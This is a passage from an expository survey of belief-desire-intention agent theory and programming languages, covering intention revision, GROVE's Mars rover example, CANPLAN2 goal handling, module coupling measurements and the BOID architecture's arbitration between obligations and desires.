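Cohen and Levesque answer that the pain need not be a *persistent* goal. If the patient later learned about a good anaesthetic, she would stop expecting pain and drop the goal without having achieved it, so she does not intend the pain now. Rao and Georgeff object that this works only if her belief might change. If she will always believe that fillings hurt, the pain persists as a goal for as long as the filling does, but whether she intends the pain should not depend on how firmly she holds that belief.

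Their repair, *strong realism*, requires each belief world to have a goal world that is a copy of it, possibly with some branches removed. It also allows goal worlds that match no belief world. Suppose the patient has two goal worlds and gets the filling in both. It hurts in the first, which is a pruned copy of a belief world, but not in the second, which she does not believe possible. Only the filling is a goal, because only the filling occurs in both worlds. She can still use her belief that it will hurt when she decides to bring a painkiller.

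The repair gives the right answer for an odd reason. The patient avoids aiming at pain only because her goals include a world she believes is impossible, and it is unclear what this world represents psychologically. Strong realism also requires her to be sure that she can achieve her goals, so a robot that is unsure whether it can get into the chemistry building could not have the goal of delivering there.

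Rao and Georgeff later considered *weak realism*, which requires only that some world be both a belief world and a goal world. An agent can then pursue a goal it is not sure is achievable, as long as it does not believe the goal is impossible. This is closer to Bratman's position on the forgetful man who intends to post his bills. *BDI Agents* compares the three conditions for desires as well.

| Condition | Connection between beliefs and goals | Cost |
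|---|---|---|
| Realism | Whatever the agent believes is also a goal | Expected side effects become goals |
| Strong realism | The agent believes it has the option of achieving its goals | Doubt about an option rules out the goal |
| Weak realism | The agent does not believe its goals are impossible | The attitudes constrain each other less |

If weak realism also applies to goals and intentions, an agent could intend something that is not one of its goals. Rao and Georgeff distinguish twelve BDI systems and argue that different purposes may call for different ones.

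None of these conditions solves a problem with possible-worlds semantics itself. Logical truths hold in every world, so the robot intends that one plus one equals two. It also intends everything that follows logically from its intentions. If it intends to deliver the box, it intends to deliver the box or burn down the library. A weaker semantics developed by Brian Chellas can partly avoid this, but it gives up useful inferences. Under it, the robot could intend to reach chemistry, and intend to hand over the box if it reaches chemistry, without intending to hand over the box.

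### Revising beliefs and intentions together

The commitment strategies specify when an intention may end but not what should replace it. Rao and Georgeff explicitly left that question for later work. Van der Hoek, Jamroga and Wooldridge argued in 2007 that a theory of intention revision must also cover belief revision, because an agent's intentions affect its beliefs about the future.

In Drew McDermott's "Little Nell" problem, an agent drops an intention because it believes the intention will be fulfilled. The robot intends to deliver the reagents, so it believes that they will arrive. It then reasons that if they are going to arrive anyway, it has nothing left to do. It drops the intention, and the reagents do not arrive. The robot has mistakenly treated its belief as independent of the intention it depended on.

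Van Zee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of belief. *Strong beliefs* concern the world and the actions it allows, whatever the agent plans. *Weak beliefs* are what follows from the agent's strong beliefs and its intentions together. An intention is a pair (*a*, *t*), a commitment to do action *a* at time *t*. Following Yoav Shoham, they treat the agent's beliefs and intentions as a database. A separate planner decides what to do, and the database keeps the results coherent.

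They argue that earlier logics neglected commitment to a *time*, and illustrate this with three versions of a household robot called Bobby. The first always switches to the latest request, so it finishes nothing. The second leaves every task until the last moment. It sets off for the groceries just before the shop closes, is delayed by an open bridge, and arrives too late to buy dinner. The third can make a schedule but not change it, so it accepts three hours of cleaning at noon and misses its two o'clock shopping trip. The second Bobby could still count as single-minded in Rao and Georgeff's sense, since it keeps its intention to make dinner until it believes dinner is impossible.

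In their main example, Bobby has enough money to buy food or cleaning equipment, but not both:

◇₀*do*(food)₀ ∧ ◇₀*do*(equip)₁ ∧ ¬◇₀(*do*(food)₀ ∧ *do*(equip)₁)

In this logic, ◇₀ means "it is possible at time 0 that", and the other subscripts give the times of the actions. Either purchase is possible alone, but not both together. The logic gives preconditions for whole sequences of actions because checking each action separately would miss this conflict.

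Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and the planner then commits it to buying equipment at time 1. Adding the new intention to the database must not change any strong beliefs, so Bobby cannot decide that it has more money and must drop the intention to buy food. If Bobby instead learns that it cannot afford food at all, a strong belief changes first. Bobby then drops the intention to buy food and the weak belief that it will have something to cook, and it may have to drop other intentions that relied on having food.

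How far the change spreads depends on what counts as coherent. Bobby only has to avoid believing that the preconditions of its intended actions will fail. It can still intend to cook unless it believes there is no other way to get food. This requirement makes revision easier, but it is weaker than Bratman's means-end coherence and can commit Bobby to unwelcome means. Suppose Bobby intends to buy food at time 0 and equipment at time 2, and could afford both only by robbing a bank at time 1. The intentions are coherent because they can be carried out, but the database may then entail that Bobby will rob the bank. The trouble now comes from a means that nobody chose rather than from a known side effect.

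In their main theorem, Van Zee and colleagues prove that a revision operator satisfies certain postulates exactly when it can be represented by orderings over models, which describe possible courses of events. They consider only events up to a fixed time so that a single formula can describe the result. The theorem characterizes coherent revision but does not show which of several coherent results would be best for Bobby, a choice that the database leaves largely to the planner.

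### GROVE and the Mars rover

Leask starts from a definition by Grant and colleagues that sets conditions on an agent's beliefs and intentions. The beliefs must be consistent. The intentions must be consistent, achievable by the agent, and not already achieved. They must also bring at least as much benefit, allowing for their cost, as any alternative set. Leask objects that Grant and colleagues treat each intended action as a single unit that cannot fail halfway. Their agent therefore cannot repair part of a plan, or notice that two plans would interfere only if carried out at the same time.

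GROVE breaks plans into steps. It finds every complete sequence of actions that would achieve each goal, then *interleaves* the sequences for different goals, merging them in every way that keeps each sequence's steps in order. It discards the combinations that the agent could not carry out and ranks the rest by preference. Leask defines a rational agent as one that carries out a combination it most prefers.

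In Leask's example, a rover on Mars has to put rock samples into a container. For each rock, it drives to the rock, picks it up, drives to the container and drops it in. Two rocks give two sequences of four steps, which can be interleaved in 70 ways. If the rover's trailer can hold both rocks, only 18 of these interleavings get both rocks into the container. For example, the rover fails if it drives to rock A and then to rock B before trying to pick up A. If each rock is four squares from the container and the rocks are two squares apart, fetching them separately takes 16 squares of driving, while fetching both in one trip takes 10. A rover that prefers shorter routes will choose the single trip.

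Several things then happen to the rover:

1. On the way to rock A, it sees an interesting third rock. It considers interleavings that include this rock, including some in which it leaves another rock behind. There is room for all three, so it adds the new one.
2. The third rock turns out to be the tip of a huge boulder. No sequence that involves picking it up will work, so the rover drops that intention and keeps the other two.
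3. After it has collected A and B, its wheels slip at the container and A falls in. The rover did not achieve this goal as planned, but it has achieved it, so it skips the remaining steps for A.
4. B falls on the ground. The rover can no longer drop B into the container, because it is not holding B, but the goal is still worth achieving. It picks B up again.

The fourth event is the most useful test of coupling, because the goal of storing B has to persist after the plan fails. GROVE handles this by recording the actions the agent has carried out and letting the agent decide how much of that progress still counts. After the fall, the rover treats the first pickup as undone and chooses the best way to continue, so it does not have to restart the whole mission when only part of a plan fails.

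Under GROVE's definition of rationality, the rover should abandon a workable plan if it finds one it prefers, even after making progress. Progress counts in favour of an intention because it leaves less to do, but having made the decision does not count in itself. Bratman's traveller, by contrast, does not reconsider by default. The idealised version of GROVE describes an agent that can compare every future instantly, and such an agent would have little need for that default.

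### Optimising and committed agents

Shakil Khan's work on prioritised goals distinguishes *optimising* agents, which switch when a higher-priority goal becomes available, from *committed* agents, which do not. In the model of his that Leask reviews, an agent ranks its goals strictly and adopts a consistent set that does at least as well on this ranking as any other. Levesque and colleagues had similarly proposed in 1990 that an agent could drop a goal that conflicted with one of higher priority.

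Suppose the delivery robot ranks medicine for the clinic above the reagents and has time for only one. The clinic is closed, so the robot sets off to deliver the reagents to chemistry. Halfway there, it hears that the clinic has opened. An optimising robot turns round, while a committed one delivers the reagents first. If the clinic then closes again, the optimising robot turns back towards chemistry, and if this happens often enough it may deliver neither. The committed robot always delivers something, but the medicine may arrive late or not at all. Neither policy is always better, for the same reason that neither bold nor cautious agents won every Tileworld trial. The 1988 override is a compromise that lets the robot consider some higher-priority goals and ignore others.

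Leask reports proofs that the beliefs and actions of an agent in Khan's model are consistent with its intentions. The results about action assume that nothing changes except through the agent's own actions. Khan's model ranks goals but not the plans for achieving them, and a new plan only has to keep the goals already adopted possible. The robot could therefore choose the right parcel but take a needlessly poor route.

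### What an agent can compute

Most of these theories describe what an ideal agent would do, and system builders have questioned whether they are useful to real agents. Creel writes that Cohen and Levesque meant their theory as a specification for designers, not as a logic for agents to reason with. A robot can satisfy "keep the goal until you believe it achieved" without proving theorems about possible worlds. The theory has influenced industrial robotics and Milind Tambe's STEAM, a system for coordinating teams of agents. *BDI Agents* takes a similar approach and proposes practical systems that simplify the logic and lose some of its expressive power.

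This defence works better for commitment strategies than for finding the best revision. Even with only one plan per rock, the rover has 70 possible interleavings for two rocks, 34,650 for three and more than 63 million for four. Leask shows that unbounded GROVE meets Grant and colleagues' conditions for rationality, although the thesis abstract claims only a weaker version that omits the requirement of greatest benefit. The stronger version requires finding the best item on a list that quickly becomes too long to search.

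Leask therefore proposes a bounded version that samples possible futures and gives conditions under which it will settle on a rational one. Sampling is promising because an agent that draws 300 workable interleavings at random has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one from the best 1 per cent, however long the full list is. But some interleavings in the best 1 per cent may be much worse than the very best, and when few interleavings work, finding 300 that do could take a long search.

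The agent also has to decide when to draw a new sample. Leask argues that the size of a change of course should match the size of the change in beliefs, but regards defining a significant change as a central difficulty. Leask writes that solving this difficulty would amount to solving the classical problem of intention reconsideration. A rover that drew 300 new samples whenever it saw a pebble would behave like the cautious agent and spend much of the Martian day planning.

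## Programming languages that separate goals from plans

A delivery robot has no time to sample hundreds of possible futures at every junction. The engineers who built the first working BDI agents avoided most of this search by writing plans in advance, so the agent only had to pick one that fit its current situation. This made agents fast enough to use but tied their goals to their plans. Later language designers have tried to separate the two again.

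### How the interpreter works

PRS dates from the mid-1980s. In 1996 Anand Rao published AgentSpeak(L), an abstract language that reduces PRS to its essentials. Practical languages such as Jason extend AgentSpeak(L). Rao and Georgeff describe an ideal cycle in which an agent generates options from incoming events, deliberates, adds the chosen options to its intentions, performs an action, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. They concede that this cycle is impractical, partly because the agent would have to work with every logical consequence of its beliefs.

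PRS makes do with less. Its beliefs are simple facts about the present, such as "the courtyard is open", and cannot include "either the corridor or the courtyard is open". Its knowledge of how to do things consists of recipes, which programmers in these languages call "plans". A recipe has the form

event : context ← body

and applies when the event occurs and the agent believes the context. The delivery robot might have three:

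deliver(reagents) : holding(reagents) ← reach(chemistry); hand_over(reagents)

reach(chemistry) : open(corridor) ← drive(corridor)

reach(chemistry) : open(courtyard) ← drive(courtyard)

A delivery then runs as follows:

1. A request to deliver the reagents arrives as an event. The robot finds the recipes that this event triggers and keeps those whose context it believes.
2. It chooses one, and the body of that recipe becomes a new intention.
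3. The first step, reach(chemistry), is a subgoal, so the interpreter posts it as another event belonging to the same intention. The robot chooses the corridor recipe and puts it on top of the delivery recipe, forming a stack.
4. The robot drives along the corridor. The interpreter removes the finished recipe from the stack, and the robot goes on to hand over the reagents.

The robot does not choose a route until it needs one, much as Bratman's traveller puts off deciding how to travel. The robot can therefore base its choice on current beliefs about which doors are open.

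These languages, however, lack Bratman's filter. Logan (2016), in *An Agent Programming Manifesto*, finds that nearly all BDI languages share only two features: choosing ready-made recipes by event and current belief, and handling failure in some way. With these features alone, an agent adopts every new goal for which it has an applicable recipe, and most interpreters then advance its intentions in turn. A robot that heard about the medicine on its way to chemistry could start a second stack and then drive one step east for the reagents, one step west for the medicine, and so on. Some languages let a programmer mark a recipe as atomic, which stops the interpreter from mixing its steps with those of other recipes, but the other intentions must then wait, however urgent they are.

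### Deployed systems

The best-described early application is OASIS, an air-traffic management system that was being tested at Sydney airport in 1995. It received live radar data and ran alongside the existing arrangements. According to Rao and Georgeff, it had one agent for each arriving aircraft and several global agents, including one that modelled the wind and one that set the order of landing. Up to 80 agents could run at once.

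The sequencing agent kept to its chosen order until it believed that all the aircraft had landed, or until it no longer believed that the next one could meet its assigned time. If the wind changed but every aircraft could still arrive on time, the agent did not recalculate, even though another order might now have been better. This policy has a benefit that Tileworld could not measure. The aircraft agents planned their flights around the assigned times, so they would have had to replan whenever the order changed.

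Engineers also used PRS and its successor, dMARS, for fault diagnosis on the space shuttle, telecommunications network management and simulated air combat. Rao and Georgeff give no results for the shuttle system, but they report that when developers replaced the combat simulator's FORTRAN rules with recipes, the time needed to change the pilots' tactics fell from two months to less than a day. They credit the high-level language, which let users write down what they knew without mastering low-level programming. That is plausible, but the figure comes from the system's developers, and rewriting the rules in another high-level language might also have saved much of the time.

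These successes did not lead to wide adoption. Logan cites a 2014 survey by Jörg Müller and Klaus Fischer that covered 152 agent applications, 46 of them mature. Only about five of the mature applications (10 per cent) clearly used a BDI platform, and all of them used JACK. The true share may be higher, because information was missing for some applications. Logan attributes the low adoption to BDI languages providing the easier parts of an intelligent agent and leaving programmers to write the hardest parts, such as handling conflicts between intentions and deciding when to drop a goal.

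### When the goal is only an event

In PRS and AgentSpeak(L), the expression reach(chemistry) is a label that triggers a plan. It does not describe a state that the interpreter could check, so the interpreter can evaluate the goal only by whether the plan succeeds.

If the robot gets to the end of the recipe, the goal counts as achieved, even if the robot left the box on the wrong desk. *Planning in BDI agents*, a survey of how BDI systems use planning algorithms, attributes the assumption that finishing a recipe achieves the goal to a class of languages with procedural goals, or "goals-to-do". The robot may also keep driving to the laboratory after a chemist has taken the box from it halfway there, because nothing in the program connects the chemist having the reagents with the event that started the trip.

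Logan describes agents that try one recipe after another as blindly committed, because they never drop a goal while they have recipes left. But they lose the goal once the recipes run out, like the delivery robot with both routes closed. They can therefore persist too long while recipes remain and then drop the goal too soon.

*Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* (Sardina and Padgham, 2007) illustrates both errors with an agent who wants to quench her thirst. She adopts the subgoal of buying a can of soda, but when she reaches the shop, the soda has sold out. The shop still has bottles of water.

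An agent written in AgentSpeak may drop the whole goal of quenching her thirst because her intention has no possible next step. An agent written in CAN or CANPLAN, two languages that make goals more persistent, may wait indefinitely for more soda. Sardina and Padgham designed CANPLAN2 so that the agent would give up on the soda and buy water.

### How CANPLAN2 drops only the soda

CANPLAN2 relies on *declarative goals*, which record what the agent wants apart from how it is pursuing it. CAN had introduced them in the form

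Goal(*φₛ*, !*e*, *φ_f*)

where *φₛ* is the state the agent wants, !*e* is the event that triggers recipes for achieving it, and *φ_f* is a condition under which the agent should give up. If *φₛ* becomes true in any way, including by luck, the goal succeeds. If the recipe finishes and *φₛ* is still false, the goal remains.

Suppose the agent has two recipes for quenching her thirst, one with soda and one with water. Each begins with a declarative goal to have the drink. Her recipe for buying soda requires her to believe that the shop has some.

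1. She chooses the soda recipe and keeps the water recipe in reserve.
2. She adopts the goal of having soda. The interpreter stores a spare copy of her recipes for buying it.
3. At the shop, she learns that there is no soda, so she cannot take the next step. A restart rule replaces the failed attempt with the spare copy.
4. She cannot begin the new attempt either, because she no longer believes that the shop has soda. In CANPLAN the restart rule could apply again, and since each restart counted as a step, the interpreter never treated the soda goal as stuck. In CANPLAN2 the rule does not restart an attempt that is identical to the spare copy, so the goal is now stuck.
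5. Another rule lets her abandon a stuck attempt if a recipe in reserve can take a step. She can buy water, so she drops the goal of having soda and adopts the goal of having water.

She keeps her goal of quenching her thirst throughout. If the shop had no water either, she would keep her current attempt and wait, because CANPLAN2 does not discard a blocked intention that still contains a declarative goal. The same rule also solves the delivery robot's problem when builders close both the corridor and the courtyard. If getting the reagents to the chemist is a declarative goal, the robot still has it when the corridor reopens.

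Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent that starts with no achieved or failed goals will have none at the end of any later cycle. They also list every reason such an agent can drop a declarative goal. The goal itself may have succeeded or failed, or a higher goal that it serves may have done so. The higher goal may also have another applicable recipe when the current one is stuck, or the agent may have looked ahead for a complete way to achieve the higher goal and found none. They call this strategy "flexible single-minded" and place it between the single-minded and open-minded strategies.

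These guarantees depend on how well the programmer writes the conditions. If the soda recipe required only that the shop be open, the agent could keep starting the recipe and returning to the empty shelf. Sardina and Padgham acknowledge this limit and assume that a recipe applies only when there is good reason to expect it to work. Likewise, a robot whose failure condition *φ_f* covers spilt reagents but not cancelled orders will keep trying to deliver an order that the chemist no longer wants.

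CANPLAN2 agents also try every applicable way of achieving a subgoal before they reconsider the goal it serves. If the thirsty agent knew of a soda machine a mile away, she would set off for it before considering the water on the shelf in front of her. This order preserves as much as possible of what she has already done, but it does not account for whether she prefers soda enough to justify walking a mile.

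### Adopting, suspending and aborting goals

Once a program stores goals separately, it can do more with them than start and finish them. CANPLAN2 has a *motivation library* of rules that propose goals when the agent holds certain beliefs. Sardina and Padgham give the rule for a cleaning robot:

RoomDirty ∧ ¬Busy ⇝ Goal(¬RoomDirty, !clean, HasWork)

An idle robot that believes the room is dirty may adopt the goal of cleaning it, and it drops the goal if other work arrives. When it is idle again, it can readopt the goal if it still believes the room is dirty. A similar rule could let the delivery robot resume a forgotten delivery when it notices the box in its tray.

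A program can also pass a declarative goal to a planner. If no recipe fits, the planner can search for a new sequence of actions to reach the desired state. The delivery robot might then find a route through the basement that its programmer never wrote down. PRS avoided such searches because they took too long, but Logan notes that by 2012 the best planners could solve over half the problems from an international competition in under a tenth of a second.

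Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues (2010), in *On the Life-Cycle of BDI Agent Goals*, describe the states a goal can pass through, from adoption until the agent has no more interest in it. An active goal may succeed or fail, and the agent may also drop it, abort it, or suspend it and resume it later. Their framework covers goals to perform a task, bring about a state, find something out, or maintain a condition. A *maintenance goal*, such as keeping the battery above 25 per cent, stays in place even while the condition holds, and the agent might never drop it.

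The programmers of Carleton University's mail robot had to repost its delivery goal after each trip to the charger. With a suspended state for goals, the robot could have suspended the delivery when its battery ran low and resumed it after charging. CANPLAN2 cannot suspend goals either, which Sardina and Padgham list among its limitations.

When a program resumes a goal, its old plan for that goal may be out of date. While the robot charges, for example, someone may close the courtyard it was about to cross. If the program resumes the old stack where it stopped, it restores an intention based on an outdated belief. Resuming only the goal and choosing a recipe again avoids that error but may repeat finished work. Aborting a goal may also require action, such as returning the reagents to the store, since deleting the goal alone would leave them in the tray.

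### Modules and reactions

An agent with more duties needs more recipes, so programmers want to divide them into modules. Paolo Busetta and colleagues introduced *capabilities* in 1999. A capability groups the beliefs, recipes and goals needed for one function and specifies which of them the rest of the agent can use. *Modularization in Belief-Desire-Intention agent programming and artifact-based environments* (Ortiz-Hernández, 2022) reviews this and later schemes. In one by Koen Hindriks, a module becomes active when the agent's beliefs and goals meet a set condition, and the agent disregards its other goals while the module runs. Like the filter in the 1988 design, this stops the agent from pursuing contradictory goals at once, but it also excludes compatible ones.

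In 2006, Peter Novák and Jürgen Dix proposed a modular architecture that divides an agent by component rather than by task. Interaction rules connect the components, and the architecture does not depend on their internal workings. The delivery robot's designer could replace a simple list of open doors with a detailed map without changing the other components. But a rule that drops the intention to use the corridor when the robot believes the corridor is closed would still couple that intention to that belief.

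In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026; extended abstract 2020) want to connect some parts of the agent more closely. They object to recipes that a change of belief can trigger without any explicit goal, such as a recipe that makes tea whenever the agent is thirsty. Only the programmer then knows what the recipe is for, and the agent cannot use it to make tea for a guest.

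The proposal gives every recipe a goal and puts the rules for reacting to events inside the recipe that needs them. The agent follows these rules only while it is pursuing the goal. On each cycle, the interpreter checks whether any goal is already satisfied, starting at the bottom of each stack because dropping a goal there removes all the subgoals above it.

Bordini and colleagues tested the idea on a negotiation in which one agent announces a task to eleven others, collects bids until all have replied or four seconds have passed, and awards a contract. Their extended version of Jason was faster than the original, which began considering replies before it had finished sending the announcement and had to search its intentions to avoid awarding the contract twice. A second language, ASTRA, also became faster. They warn that the speed advantage may be specific to this application, and they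 put more weight on the clearer link between goals and reactions.

That link suits bids, which matter only while the agent is collecting them. A low-battery rule inside the delivery recipe would be riskier, because it would stop working once the robot had delivered the box. The programmer should instead make keeping the battery charged a maintenance goal with its own rule. Nested recipes are also harder to change. The interpreter searches the current intention first, so another part of the program cannot override a recipe there. Programmers have to leave a recipe outside if they want others to be able to replace it.

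### Measuring the coupling of modules

Ortiz-Hernández tested modules on a system of agents that auction building work. The module scheme uses *namespaces*, prefixes that keep identical names apart, so the price in one auction does not overwrite the price in another. The starting system had two agents running auctions and two companies bidding. Ortiz-Hernández built it with and without modules, then extended each version six times.

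The study measures coupling by counting every time one module uses another's components. It also counts the edits to existing code that each extension needed.

| Stage | Coupling, modular | Coupling, non-modular | Edits, modular | Edits, non-modular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting system | 422 | 616 | – | – |
| 1. Extend the deadline if an auction has no winner | 470 | 752 | 14 | 21 |
| 2. Add two bidders | 876 | 1,247 | 2 | 2 |
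| 3. Add two more bidders | 1,284 | 1,681 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Print the progress of auctions | 1,357 | 1,830 | 2 | 10 |
| 5. Record statistics | 1,736 | 2,468 | 10 | 34 |
| 6. Delegate tasks to the winners | 1,651 | 2,499 | 10 | 21 |

The modular version needed 40 edits in total, and the non-modular version needed 90. Adding bidders took equally few edits in both, because Jason could already load the bidding code from a separate file. Modules helped most when several parts of the agent had to respond to the same event, such as the close of an auction. Each module could have its own recipe for the event, whereas without modules the programmer had to keep rewriting a single recipe.

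Coupling was lower in the modular version at every stage, but it roughly quadrupled in both versions as the system grew. The gap widened from 194 to 848, which seems to support the study's suggestion that modules help more as a program grows. However, the modular score was 24 to 38 per cent lower throughout, with no steady trend in the percentage.

The abstract also claims better *cohesion*, meaning that the parts of each module belong together, but the study's figures show the reverse. The study measured cohesion by counting the separate clusters of connected components within a module, and a graphical summary, *Modularization in Belief Desire Intention-agent programming and artifact-based environments*, confirms that higher values mean less cohesion. The non-modular version scored 1.0 throughout, while the modular one started at 1.50 and improved to 1.25. This may be due more to a weakness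 in the measure than to the modules, since a tangled program in which everything connects to everything else would also score 1.0.

The same team designed the modules, wrote both versions and chose the extensions. One reviewer in PeerJ's *Review History* (2022) asked for more than one case study to support the claims, but the published article evaluates only the auctions. The results show that namespaces can save edits in a system with many simultaneous auctions, but not how much time other programmers would save on other systems.

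### Coupling in code and coupling between attitudes

The auction study measures how often one part of a program refers to another, whereas coupling between attitudes concerns what else has to change when an agent changes a belief, goal or intention. A designer can reduce either without reducing the other. Ortiz-Hernández deliberately left Jason's interpreter unchanged, so an event-goal moved into a module is still dropped when its recipes fail. Conversely, someone could write a whole CANPLAN2 agent in one file, and the agent would still have the goal of quenching thirst after giving up on the soda.

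Separating modules can weaken connections that an agent needs. Beliefs in different namespaces are separate, so a delivery module might record that a corridor is open while a recharging module records that it is closed. If both modules use the same sensor, the system updates both beliefs, but it does not reconcile conclusions drawn separately in each module. Their plans may also conflict, even if the modules contain few references to each other.

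Bratman requires all of an agent's plans to be consistent with one another, so some process has to compare them. Sardina and Padgham suggest adding a test to CANPLAN2 that would stop an agent from adopting a goal that conflicts with one it already has. This would restore part of the compatibility filter, but without an override, a new goal (the medicine) could never displace an existing one (the reagents). Programmers could instead give each recipe a condition about the agent's other intentions. Logan objects that they could then no longer tell when a recipe applies without looking at other recipes.

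Logan would rather extend the BDI architecture so that agents could deliberate about their goals and intentions without each programmer having to write the code for it. Such agents would need to know what resources their plans use and which results they prefer, but Logan points out that most BDI languages can't represent either.

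## Separate components for desires, obligations and values

In a language such as CANPLAN2, a delivery robot can keep the goal of delivering reagents after a plan for it fails, but it mostly takes its goals as given. When a chemist asks for reagents, the robot adopts the goal of delivering them. The motivation library lets the robot propose some goals for itself, but each rule in the library only triggers a goal and doesn't record what purpose the goal serves. If delivering medicine to the clinic then conflicts with delivering the reagents, the program contains no reason to prioritize one over the other.

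BDI theorists had neglected the step from desires to goals. Dignum, Kinny and Sonenberg, in *From Desires, Obligations and Norms to Goals*, call desires "the Cinderella of the BDI trinity". They note that most formal theories represent either desires or goals but not both. Desires can conflict, but goals have to be achievable together, so some process has to turn desires into goals. An agent that deals with others also has reasons to act other than its own desires, such as promises it has made.

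### Four sets of rules

*The BOID Architecture* (Broersen, Dastani and colleagues, 2001) gives an agent four components, one each for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. Obligations are motives from outside the agent, desires are motives from within, and intentions are left over from earlier decisions. Each component is a set of conditional rules of the form *a* ↪ *w*, which means "if *a*, then *w*, unless *w* contradicts something already accepted".

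The agent uses these rules to build up a set of statements about what it will believe and pursue:

1. It starts with its observations, which no rule can override.
2. It applies its belief rules until they add nothing more.
3. It goes to the next component in a fixed order of priority, applies one rule, and returns to its beliefs to work out what follows.
4. It stops when no rule in any component applies, and passes the result to a planner.

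A rule that the agent applies early can block a later one, so the order of the components settles conflicts between them. In one of the paper's examples, someone intends to go to the cinema but is obliged to visit his mother. The conflict needs four rules, in which ⊤ marks a rule with no condition:

- Intention: ⊤ ↪ cinema
- Obligation: ⊤ ↪ visit
- Belief: cinema ↪ ¬visit
- Belief: visit ↪ ¬cinema

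A *stable* agent puts intentions before obligations and desires, and an *open-minded* agent puts them last. Both put beliefs first, but here no belief rule applies until another component has added something.

| Step | Stable agent | Open-minded agent |
|---|---|---|
| First rule from another component | The intention adds "cinema" | The obligation adds "visit" |
| Return to beliefs | A belief adds "no visit" | A belief adds "no cinema" |
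| Remaining motive | The obligation no longer applies | The intention no longer applies |
| Result | Goes to the cinema | Visits his mother |

Any conflicting obligation or desire is enough to make this open-minded agent give up an intention. (Rao and Georgeff's open-minded agent gives one up only when it no longer has the corresponding goal.)

The two agents have the same rules and the same method of calculation, so a designer can turn one into the other by changing a single setting. If beliefs always come first, the other three components can follow in six orders. An agent is selfish if its desires come before its obligations, and social if they come after. Broersen and colleagues wrote a prototype in Prolog to test different types of agent on their examples. In one example, an agent intends to go to a conference, wants a good hotel and ought not to spend too much, but a secretary has already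 booked an expensive flight. The social version takes a cheap hotel, and the selfish version takes the good one.

A single order also ignores how serious a conflict is. The stable agent goes to the cinema whether his mother wants company or has just gone into hospital. He behaves like an agent that has the 1988 compatibility filter but no override. The open-minded agent has the opposite problem, because his intentions settle only the questions that his obligations and desires leave open. Broersen and colleagues allow an agent to resolve such conflicts differently when something triggers reconsideration, but they do not specify what would trigger it.

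Beliefs take priority to prevent wishful thinking. An agent that wants a long holiday but believes it cannot get time off should not conclude that it will have one. Taken literally, this priority would also stop an agent from wanting to change anything. In *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005) consider an agent that believes its fence is white and wants it to be green. They answer that the two do not conflict because the belief is about the present and the desire is about the future. A designer therefore has to include times in the rules, or the delivery robot's belief that the reagents are not at chemistry will block its desire to have them there.

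The 2005 paper specifies each component by the output it gives for each input, so a designer can rebuild one without changing the others, as in Novák and Dix's modular architecture. The components can also treat their inputs differently: the belief component includes the agent's observations in its output, but the desire component does not have to include the agent's beliefs. So a patient who wants to go to the dentist and believes that it will hurt does not come to desire the pain, a result that was hard to get with Cohen and Levesque's realism. This benefit lasts only while the outputs are kept separate. In the 2001 design, the set passed to the planner contains both the visit and the pain.

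Ordering the components cannot settle a conflict within one of them. Broersen and colleagues take an example from earlier work by Dignum and others, in which Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris and cannot do both. If he is not going to do Bob's task, he must tell Bob. Even if the task is trivial, Al will look unreliable if he says nothing, and this consequence appears only once he has decided against Bob. The full version of BOID therefore works out a complete outcome for each choice, and a further component selects one. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select, such as choosing at random, preferring the outcome that satisfies more desires, or preferring the one that overlaps most with the others, but they concede that all have drawbacks.

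### Desires, promises and social norms

Dignum and colleagues add obligations and norms as further sources of motives. They define an obligation as something an agent owes to a particular other agent, usually because of something it chose to do, with a penalty for breaking it. A norm is a more lasting expectation that applies to every member of a group or everyone in a certain role.

Their agent makes decisions in two stages. In the first, it balances its desires, obligations and norms and adopts a consistent set of goals. In the second, it works out how to achieve those goals and forms intentions. Its existing goals also influence the first stage, because an agent strongly committed to a goal should replace it only with a much better one.

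The paper's example is a software agent that has to buy a book cheaply. It bids $35 on eBay and asks a broker called El Cheapo to find a copy for under $30. When its owner suddenly needs the book by Monday, it also orders one from Amazon for $40. Then the eBay bid wins, and El Cheapo finds a copy for $28. The owner wants only one copy and can spend at most $50. Cancelling the Amazon order costs $10.

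| Supplier to pay | Total cost | Motive that favours it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $40 | Obligations, because breaking this one has the clearest penalty |
| eBay | $35 + $10 = $45 | Norms, because public commitments come first |
| El Cheapo | $28 + $10 = $38 | The desire to spend as little as possible |

Dignum and colleagues explain why no neutral formula will combine such rankings in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy a few reasonable conditions, including that it respects any preference all the rankings share and that no single ranking always decides the result. Jon Doyle and Michael Wellman showed that the same problem arises when one agent combines several rankings of its own.

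The book purchase can illustrate the problem if we assume a full ranking for each component. By cost, the agent's desires rank El Cheapo first, then Amazon, then eBay. Suppose its obligations rank Amazon first, then eBay, then El Cheapo, and its norms rank eBay first, then El Cheapo, then Amazon. A majority vote on each pair then produces a cycle, with El Cheapo above Amazon, Amazon above eBay, and eBay above El Cheapo, each by two rankings to one.

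The paper considers three ways to resolve conflicts between motives. The first is to always give one source of motives priority, as in BOID. The agent is "dutiful" if obligations come first, "social" if norms do and "hedonistic" if desires do. The second is to put all the motives on a common scale, so that a very strong desire can outweigh a minor obligation. But fixed weights don't adjust to the situation. Ten dollars should matter less to an agent as its income rises, and a promise should matter more if the agent knows and trusts the other party.

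The third is a set of simple rules. The main one is to choose the option that at least two of the three sources prefer. Dignum and colleagues defend this rule case by case. For instance, if obligations and norms agree against a desire, the agent should comply, because sanctions could get in the way of its later goals. They offer the rule for choices between two options, or for larger choices in which two sources share a favourite, so it does not settle the book example.

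In the story, the agent persuades Amazon to waive the fee, cancels the eBay bid after finding that the seller had misdescribed the goods, and pays El Cheapo. None of the three methods produced this sensible behaviour. Once two of its obligations no longer applied, the agent did not have to rank them.

### Motives that outlast their goals

In *Towards More Flexible BDI Agents* (2012), Adel, Ramdane and Sahnoun traced an agent's goals back to lasting motives. Each motive has a *priority*, which is its importance, and an *intensity*, which rises and falls with circumstances. Both are numbers between 0 and 1. Each motive also has a list of alternative goals that would satisfy it. The delivery robot might have the motive of keeping the clinic supplied, which becomes more intense as the clinic's stock runs down. It could satisfy this motive by fetching the medicine itself or getting another robot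 to fetch it.

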